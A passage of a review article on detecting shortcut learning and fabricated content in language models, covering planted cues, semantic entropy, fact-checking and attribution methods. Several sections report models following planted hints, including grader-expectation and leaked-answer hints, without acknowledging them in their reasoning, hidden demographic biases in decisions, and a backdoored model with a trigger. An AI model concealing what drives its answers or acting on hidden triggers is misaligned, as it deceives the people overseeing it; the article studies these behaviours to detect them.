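# Interpretability methods for detecting spurious shortcuts and fabricated content in language models

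## Shortcuts, fabrications and what there is to inspect inside a model

Large language models are neural networks that write text one fragment at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next fragment is. Interpretability is the study of the intermediate numbers in this computation. Some researchers use it to look for failures that a reader cannot find in the finished text: right answers based on an irrelevant cue, and invented facts written as fluently as true ones.

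A film-review classifier shows how a model can learn a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label reviews as positive or negative. They had tied one actor's name to praise and another's to criticism in the training data. In their example, a reviewer sits down excitedly to watch a Morgan Freeman film and dozes off, which a human reader would take as a sign that the review is negative. The trained models gave the planted names so much weight that a name often changed the predicted label. When a review's sentiment matches the one tied to the name, relying on the name gives the correct label, and someone who sees only the label has no reason to suspect a shortcut.

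Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation, along with a wrong year.

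### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The standard treatment, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is mostly about image recognition. It classifies the rules a network might learn by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A rule that relies on a shortcut works on both but fails when the data change in some systematic way. The intended rule works in all three cases.

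Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes were moved, so it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have scored just as well on the first test, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the same layout could not show which of the three rules the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Its performance dropped on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

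Unlike ordinary errors, shortcuts mostly produce right answers, so accuracy on familiar data is a poor way to detect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that two models can produce the same outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle ones. This difference matters because a test set covers a tiny part of what people will later type in, and the models may behave differently on the rest.

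Finding a suspicious cue in the training data does not show that a model relies on it either. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note in *UNMASK* that a model trained on MNLI may still not use the word to make its predictions. To test this, they had a language model edit such cues out of the text while keeping the meaning, and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. The test confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT, an older text model, and six for its relative RoBERTa, which did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. On film-review sentiment it confirmed none. Whether a cue in the data becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the particular trained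 model.

### Fabrications

A fabrication is false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. Most papers call this hallucination and use the word loosely. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or invented without reliable grounding. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would restrict the term to incorrect answers that express no doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it that way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

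Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods, separating openly uncertain answers from confident errors, and the detectors among them flagged the uncertain answers more often. A good published score for "hallucination detection" may therefore come partly from flagging answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe...", which already carry a warning. Confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check.

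Fabrications are one kind of error. Kalai and colleagues reserve the term hallucination for plausible falsehoods, which excludes errors that mislead nobody, such as a misspelt greeting. They give two reasons why models hallucinate. First, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its initial training. Second, although later training could teach the model to abstain, most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains.

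Lying is different from fabrication. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise limits the term to cases where the speaker knows the correct answer, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) adds that the speaker must have an incentive to give a false one. A fabrication doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, although it can have the same wording as a lie.

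A false answer is not necessarily a lie, however, even when the model has stored the right one. Kim and colleagues put the same question to a model in many wordings and settings. Some wrong answers became right under at least one rephrasing that added no information, so the model could retrieve the fact but had not done so every time. Other answers stayed wrong in every variant. Some false answers arise from a strong learned link to the subject of the question, and researchers call these associated hallucinations.

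A reviewer who lacks the facts is poorly placed to spot any of this. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, found them by scanning 4,841 accepted papers. The citations were in 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five expert reviewers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one reference to a non-existent work at three language-technology conferences over 2024 and 2025. Reviewers may seldom check reference lists, so these counts measure what review misses in practice more than what experts would miss if they tried. Still, a made-up reference with a plausible title and authors looks real until somebody searches for it.

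The problem persists in the best current models, though to varying degrees. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. This implies that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it does not get right, at 4%.

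### From prompt to answer

Nearly all these models are transformers, which have only a few kinds of parts. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers. The list is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

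Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head copies information between tokens: it assigns a weight to each earlier token and to the current one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. The MLP works on each token separately and adds a transformed version of what is already there; researchers often associate MLPs with the retrieval of stored facts. Eshuijs and colleagues write the whole step, with some technical details left out, as

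xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + aˡ + mˡ

where xˡ is the residual stream on entering layer l, aˡ is the sum of what the attention heads add and mˡ is what the MLP adds. Any such list of numbers, at one layer for one token, is an activation, or hidden state.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and runs again. A classifier needs only one run. The film-review model compares only the logits of "A" (negative) and "B" (positive).

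Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take what a single head added and calculate how far that contribution alone pushes towards "A" over "B". Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input and lets the rest of the computation run, to see whether the answer changes. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to an activation to push behaviour one way.

Individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation, and whose strength they can measure in any activation. A direction might track whether a text is about France, or whether the model can recall facts about a person. This requires access to the activations, which people using a model through a company's interface usually lack.

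### Present, used, and reliable on new data

Claims about what researchers find in activations come in three strengths, which are easily confused. The weakest is that some information is present. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "fabricated", from activations. Success suggests that the activations contain something correlated with the label, which may not be the labelled property itself. A sufficiently flexible probe can also succeed by fitting noise. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and checking how much better it does on the real ones. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

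A model can also carry information that it never uses, so a researcher has to intervene to show that the information affects the output. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a direction in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, that was active on names the model had no facts about, such as the invented basketball player Wilson Brown. When they added this direction to the activations, the smallest chat model declined almost every question about unknown people, films, cities and songs. They also added random directions as a comparison. The added vector was about twice the size of the activation, so this test alone shows that the direction can drive refusals, but not that it normally does. Their reverse test gives better evidence that it normally does. They altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the direction, and refusals fell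 sharply. If refusals had not fallen, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model may hold the same information in a second place.

Only a test on new data can show whether a detector generalises, preferably with data that differ from the training set in the way real use will. Ferrando and colleagues checked their directions on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" direction was active more often. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted trigger that switched it to harmful behaviour. A simple probe, fitted to examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, identified the triggered inputs almost perfectly. The probe worked even though nobody had shown that the model used the direction it found. Conversely, a model may rely heavily on a direction for one kind of question, and a detector built on that direction may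 still fail on another kind.

### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspicious answers. Suppose it scores ten answers. Four are fabrications, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six are sound, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random fabrication scores above a random sound answer. Four fabrications and six sound answers make 24 pairs. The fabrications at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all six sound answers, the one at 0.6 scores above five, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The fabrication therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

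Acting on the scores requires choosing a threshold. At 0.55, the detector flags three of the four fabrications, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the six sound answers, a false positive rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every fabrication but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

AUROC does not depend on how common fabrications are, but the usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on it. If 20 answers in 1,000 are fabrications, the same detector at the 0.55 threshold catches 15 of them and raises about 163 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve flags a real fabrication. Some studies therefore report recall at a fixed low false positive rate, often 1%. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 raises no false alarms but misses half the fabrications.

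## What tests of the output alone can show

Output-based methods use only a model's text, including repeated samples, and its token probabilities where available. Most of them work even on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Reading activations is worth the extra effort only if it reveals failures that these methods miss.

### Removing a suspected cue

Counterfactual testing means editing out a cue while keeping the meaning, as Ravuru and Srivastava did. Suppose the second sentence of an MNLI pair is "The man never left the house". It could be changed to "The man stayed in the house the whole time", which has the same relation to the first sentence. If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" drops, the word "never" was contributing to it.

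It is hard to know which cues to try. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose them. The model read training examples without their labels and wrote each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers then kept the rules that statistical tests linked to a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Ten rules passed for MNLI. Three concerned words shared by the two sentences, which make "follows" more likely to be the right label. Others concerned negation and the length of the second sentence.

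For each surviving rule, GPT-4o made small edits to the sentences so that they no longer matched the rule. Code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the relation between the sentences had not changed. A cue counted as exploited if removing it lowered the probability of its label significantly and by more than three percentage points on average. BERT exploited nine of the ten cues. The tenth, which RoBERTa did not exploit either, had looked like a strong candidate because the odds of "contradiction" are ten times as high when "always" or "every" appears in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second.

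In an audit of 100 edits, the original label was still correct for 94. The other six edits changed the correct label, so a sound classifier could change its answers on them and move the average by as much as six points. The evidence for a cue whose effect is barely above the three-point threshold is therefore weaker than the evidence for one with a large effect. When several cues occurred together, the edits removed them all, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the single cue.

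Retraining gives separate evidence that the cues mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that discourages it from learning what the cues alone can predict. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that answer "follows" whenever the two sentences share words. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the earlier level. The HANS figure is an average over three training runs that varied considerably (standard deviation 4.4 points). RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points.

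A test like this could also go wrong by finding shortcuts everywhere. The film reviews, on which it confirmed no cue, served as a control. In each of two sets of reviews, the statistics had picked out ten words or phrases associated with a positive or negative label. Five in one set and eight in the other were common enough to test, and removing them moved BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because reviewers use words of praise to express a positive view, and an edit that removes those words but keeps the review positive has to substitute other praise. So a strong correlation alone does not make the test find a shortcut. However, the control covers only one training run of one model, and it cannot show how many real shortcuts the test misses.

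Ravuru and Srivastava did not try the edits on any large generative model. They searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for cues but did not test a model, so those results concern only the data.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on seven larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student, and wrote out their reasoning. For each task, another language model looked at 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might sway the decision. It then wrote paired versions of hundreds or thousands of applications, one promoting the attribute and one removing or reversing it. The researchers flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly and the tested model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases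 where the decision flipped.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female applicants without giving this as a reason, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested that they were Black. Most of these shifts were between three and five percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. These cues were irrelevant to the task, and the written reasons did not reveal their effect. But nobody has shown that they are shortcuts in the strict sense, meaning cues that the models learned because they predicted the right answer in training.

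To estimate how many hidden biases their method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to favour or penalise particular attributes. In 40 cases they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the method flagged 34 of them (85%). In another 40 the model stated the bias openly, and the method correctly flagged none as hidden. An explicit instruction probably has a stronger and cleaner effect than a bias picked up in training, so the method is likely to catch a smaller share of trained biases. All three tasks also require a yes-or-no answer. To test a model that writes free text, researchers would first have to decide what to measure.

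### Looking claims up

The most direct test for fabrication is to look the claim up. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, automates this. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), it uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search the web for each and judge whether the results support it. VeriScore works similarly but first picks out the claims that a source could verify. Checking every claim separately takes a lot of computation, and *EAVer* (2026) notes that related claims lead to redundant searches. VeriFastScore reduces the computation with a trained eight-billion-parameter model that, once given the evidence, extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass.

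*EAVer* also proposes the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a checker labels as supported. If an answer contains 20 unsupported claims and the checker approves three, the rate is 15%. This is the most harmful mistake a checker can make, because a fabrication that appears verified is worse than one that was never checked.

A fact-checking model can fail to find the evidence or can misread it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes of error in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model 293 claims to check, some derived from Wikipedia and some from real-world disputes. In one condition, the model searched small stores containing only evidence that human annotators had selected, so almost any search would succeed. A single search found a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

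The model still made many mistakes. The final answer was "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18 it reached a verdict, but an automatic consistency check changed it to "not enough information". For example, one claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The check changed this verdict because no passage backed it. On the real-world claims, accuracy was only 65.0%, about six points lower than it would have been without these checks.

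When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with about twenty million Wikipedia passages and full archives of web pages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan its own searches did not restore it. A stronger model would probably misread less, although abstentions and overturned verdicts also occurred with ten judges from eight model families, all reading the same evidence. Search is therefore a fallible standard, but its evidence comes from outside the model, so an error the model makes every time is no harder to refute than one it makes once.

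### Asking again

When there is no source to check against, differences between a model's answers to the same question can be a reason to doubt them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates when asked more than once for Kalai's birthday. Self-consistency checks sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree.

Token probabilities take less computation to obtain because they require only a single answer, but they are hard to interpret. A word can have a low probability because of the model's uncertainty about the fact or because the same fact could be phrased in several ways. *HalluEntity*, a benchmark that marks the individual names and other entities a model got wrong, compared methods that use these probabilities to detect errors on 17 models. Methods based on individual token probabilities tended to flag too much text as wrong. Methods that took context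 into account did better, but still not well.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed the problem of phrasing by measuring disagreement between meanings. Their method draws ten answers and groups them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is

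H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a cluster and the sum runs over all clusters. With access to token probabilities, p comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. Without it, p is simply the share of the samples that fall in the cluster, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

Suppose ten answers are grouped by meaning into clusters of seven, two and one. Their entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. Ten identical answers would give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

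Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, scored 0.69. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70, and a simple classifier trained on activations did no better. The tests used open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions ranging from trivia to biomedicine and school mathematics.

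With an AUROC of 0.79, the method misses many errors and raises some false alarms. Some of these mistakes come from the way it clusters answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and so flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts must first be split into separate claims, because a model that writes a biography twice may mention different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who were notable but not widely covered online, and split the results into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the method measured how closely the answers agreed with one another and with the original claim. This again did better than asking GPT-4 whether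 the claim was true, but it takes many extra runs of the model to check one paragraph.

Farquhar and colleagues detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the claims change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method catches some of these errors even when the answer sounds entirely confident.

### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reported everything that influenced the answer, reading it would be enough to find a shortcut. To check whether it does, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong option, select the cases in which the model switches to that option, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

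The experiment goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models without appearing in the models' explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the experiment in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

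Young gave 12 open-weight models six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the acknowledgment rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, apparently in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

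The share of answers counted as acknowledging the hint also depends heavily on how they are judged. Young judged the same answers a second way, accepting any reasoning that contained telltale keywords and sending the rest to a panel of three models. The table gives the share under each method.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
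| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method accepts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the opinion, appears to work out the problem itself and picks the professor's option can pass the keyword test but fail the judge's. It also matters which text people see, because by a rough keyword count about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

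A missing acknowledgement of a hint also doesn't prove that the reasoning is fake. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that the usual count classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every model, task and hint tested, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to take an option more seriously, and the argument it then writes down might really produce the answer. The explanation would be incomplete, but its steps would be genuine.

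The most recent measurement, by Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, covers 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model hints on 60 science questions that it had answered correctly at least twice in four attempts, to avoid counting cases where it took the hint because it was stuck. Simple hints gave the wrong answer in a metadata tag. Complex hints required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. Counting letters from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

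All 11 models followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that option when given no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always showed the calculation. One explanation is that a model has to write out a calculation it cannot do silently. But models also tended to write out puzzles they could have solved silently, and training that penalised this habit might remove it.

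This is reassuring for failures that require several steps of reasoning, but shortcuts seldom do. The word "never" or an actor's name can affect an answer without any written reasoning. In this respect shortcuts resemble the simple hints, whose influence is least often acknowledged in models' written reasoning.

### What escapes these tests

Counterfactual testing cannot find a cue that nobody proposes. Ravuru and Srivastava's method can test only patterns that fit in a line of code, which leaves out topic and style. Arcuschin and colleagues depend on the cues that a language model generates from 30 applications. When they repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found a preference for one gender in every run but a preference for good English in only four. An actor's name like the one that Eshuijs and colleagues planted would be easy to write as a rule, but someone would first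 have to suspect that name among the many in a collection of film reviews.

Consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning, and compared them with wrong answers that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the dataset, but its AUROC on the repeated errors was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This is almost inevitable, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero and so looks safer than a correct answer that varies a little. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. Some repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training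 data or from strong correlations between a subject and a wrong answer.

Asking a different model would expose many of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When the two models disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

Search can settle this when a source exists. For an obscure birthday there may be none, and finding nothing does not show that a date is false. Checkers handle such cases badly. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved the Wikipedia claims from the small stores to the full collection, the drop in accuracy came from claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", for which the only correct response was to withhold a verdict. They also report that no system in a recent competition on real-world claims scored above 0.1 out of 1 on those with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

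Reasons that a model doesn't write down are the hardest to find from its output alone, because in ordinary use nobody has planted a hint or knows what to look for. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models' written reasoning with their activations. They trained a probe to detect when a hint had made the answer it suggested much more probable. When the probe detected this influence, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in 23.1%. The study's probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples.

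Hong and colleagues also found written reasoning steps that they could not detect in the activations. To name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, for example, a model should first identify the spouse, Justin Bieber. In 32% to 54% of such two-step questions, depending on the model, the written reasoning named the intermediate person or thing but the probe did not detect it. The models may have reached the answer more directly, without using the step they wrote, or they may have held the information in a form that the probe could not read.

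## Experiments with planted shortcuts

An interpretability method might indicate that a film-review classifier relied on the word "eastwood". This is hard to check with an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the classifier relied on. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts by adding a cue to the training data, tying it to a label and confirming that the trained model uses it. They then know at least one cue the model uses before they test a method, and can score the method by whether it finds that cue.

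When no cue has been planted, researchers often judge a method by altering the text according to the method's own ratings and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in some of these tests, a method may score better simply because its ratings leave more information in the altered text.

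### Rating the importance of words

Word-importance methods score each input token's contribution to the prediction. The simplest use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each number in a token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) changed slightly. This gives a list of numbers for each token, which must be combined into one score. One option is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, called the L2 norm. Another, called gradient times input, multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

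One of these scores can be zero when the other is not. If a token's gradient is (3, 4) and its embedding is (4, −3), the gradient's length is 5, but the sum of products is 12 − 12 = 0.

When a model is already very certain, small changes to the input barely affect its output, so the gradient is close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a blank input, moving in small steps to the real text and averaging the gradients along the way. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the real and the blank embedding. LIME needs only the model's output, not its gradients. It hides random subsets of the words, records the model's predictions and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight.

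In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues to find out which of these methods to trust. On one real review, two methods had given conflicting scores to the word "eastwood", which ranked highest of any word by gradient length and lowest by gradient times input. The team used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each collection, and these contained invented tokens that determined the label.

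They used three kinds of cue: a single token, a token that affected the label only when a second one was also present, and a pair whose order set the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair in a blog post of the same title. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

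Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the cues. On test sets where only the cue determined the label, every model trained with cues scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. On ordinary text, the models trained with cues were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than the others, a difference a developer would hardly notice.

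Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the cue's tokens that a method put at the top of its ranking. The table gives results on the short reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME are from one of the better settings of each method.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
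|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

For BERT, gradient length had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of cue and dataset, and never below 0.87. For the LSTM, it found only about half the tokens of a two-token cue. Gradient times input worked well for the LSTM on these reviews but badly for BERT.

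Small choices within a method also mattered. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the values in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients uses a token to represent blank input, and changing it from the mask token to the padding token cut precision on the ordered pair from 0.71 to 0.14. A developer who has validated a method on one model therefore has little reason to trust it on another without repeating the test.

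These cues were also unusually easy to detect, because each consisted of one or two invented tokens that completely determined the label. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the test with shortcuts based on grammar or on overlap between two texts, which are harder to show by highlighting words.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts containing several worked examples, most of which fitted more than one rule. A single example showed which rule was right, and the researchers checked whether importance scores picked it out. Gradient-based scores were generally harder to use with larger models.

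### When nobody knows the cue

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for in each ranking, but a developer with a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with image models. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background, and it always appeared with one particular class.

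A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class associated with the signal. A model counted as normal if the figure was below 10%. The researchers could then compare explanations from the two kinds of model.

The first kind of explanation was a heatmap, the image counterpart of word-importance scores. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model was using it. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur.

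On images without the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that a model was faulty. Most looked rather different for faulty and normal models, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, but a developer who has only the faulty model cannot make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for models that relied on a planted signal was 4. Among people who saw explanations but had not heard about possible spurious signals, the median was 3 for each of three explanation methods. The explanations lowered people's confidence but did not lead them to reject the model.

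Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes, so it can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some types of explanation may be effective, and proposes a way to compare all types when the signal is unknown.

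### Actor names in film reviews

An importance score can identify a word that affected a model's prediction but doesn't show how the model used it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens looked for the parts of GPT-2 that use an actor's name to predict a review's sentiment. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of film reviews. They used software to locate the actors' names so that they could replace them with other names of the same gender, and they shortened each review to about two sentences around a name. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

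The paper gives the share of training reviews with a planted name as 0.3% in one place and 0.03% in another. Its count of 72 out of 24,862 reviews comes to about 0.3%. The test set contained about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions. The table shows how many the model classified correctly.

| Review | Actor tied to praise | Original actor | Actor tied to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
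| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

The opposing actor lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. On negative reviews, accuracy fell well below the 50% that guessing would give. The matching actor raised accuracy.

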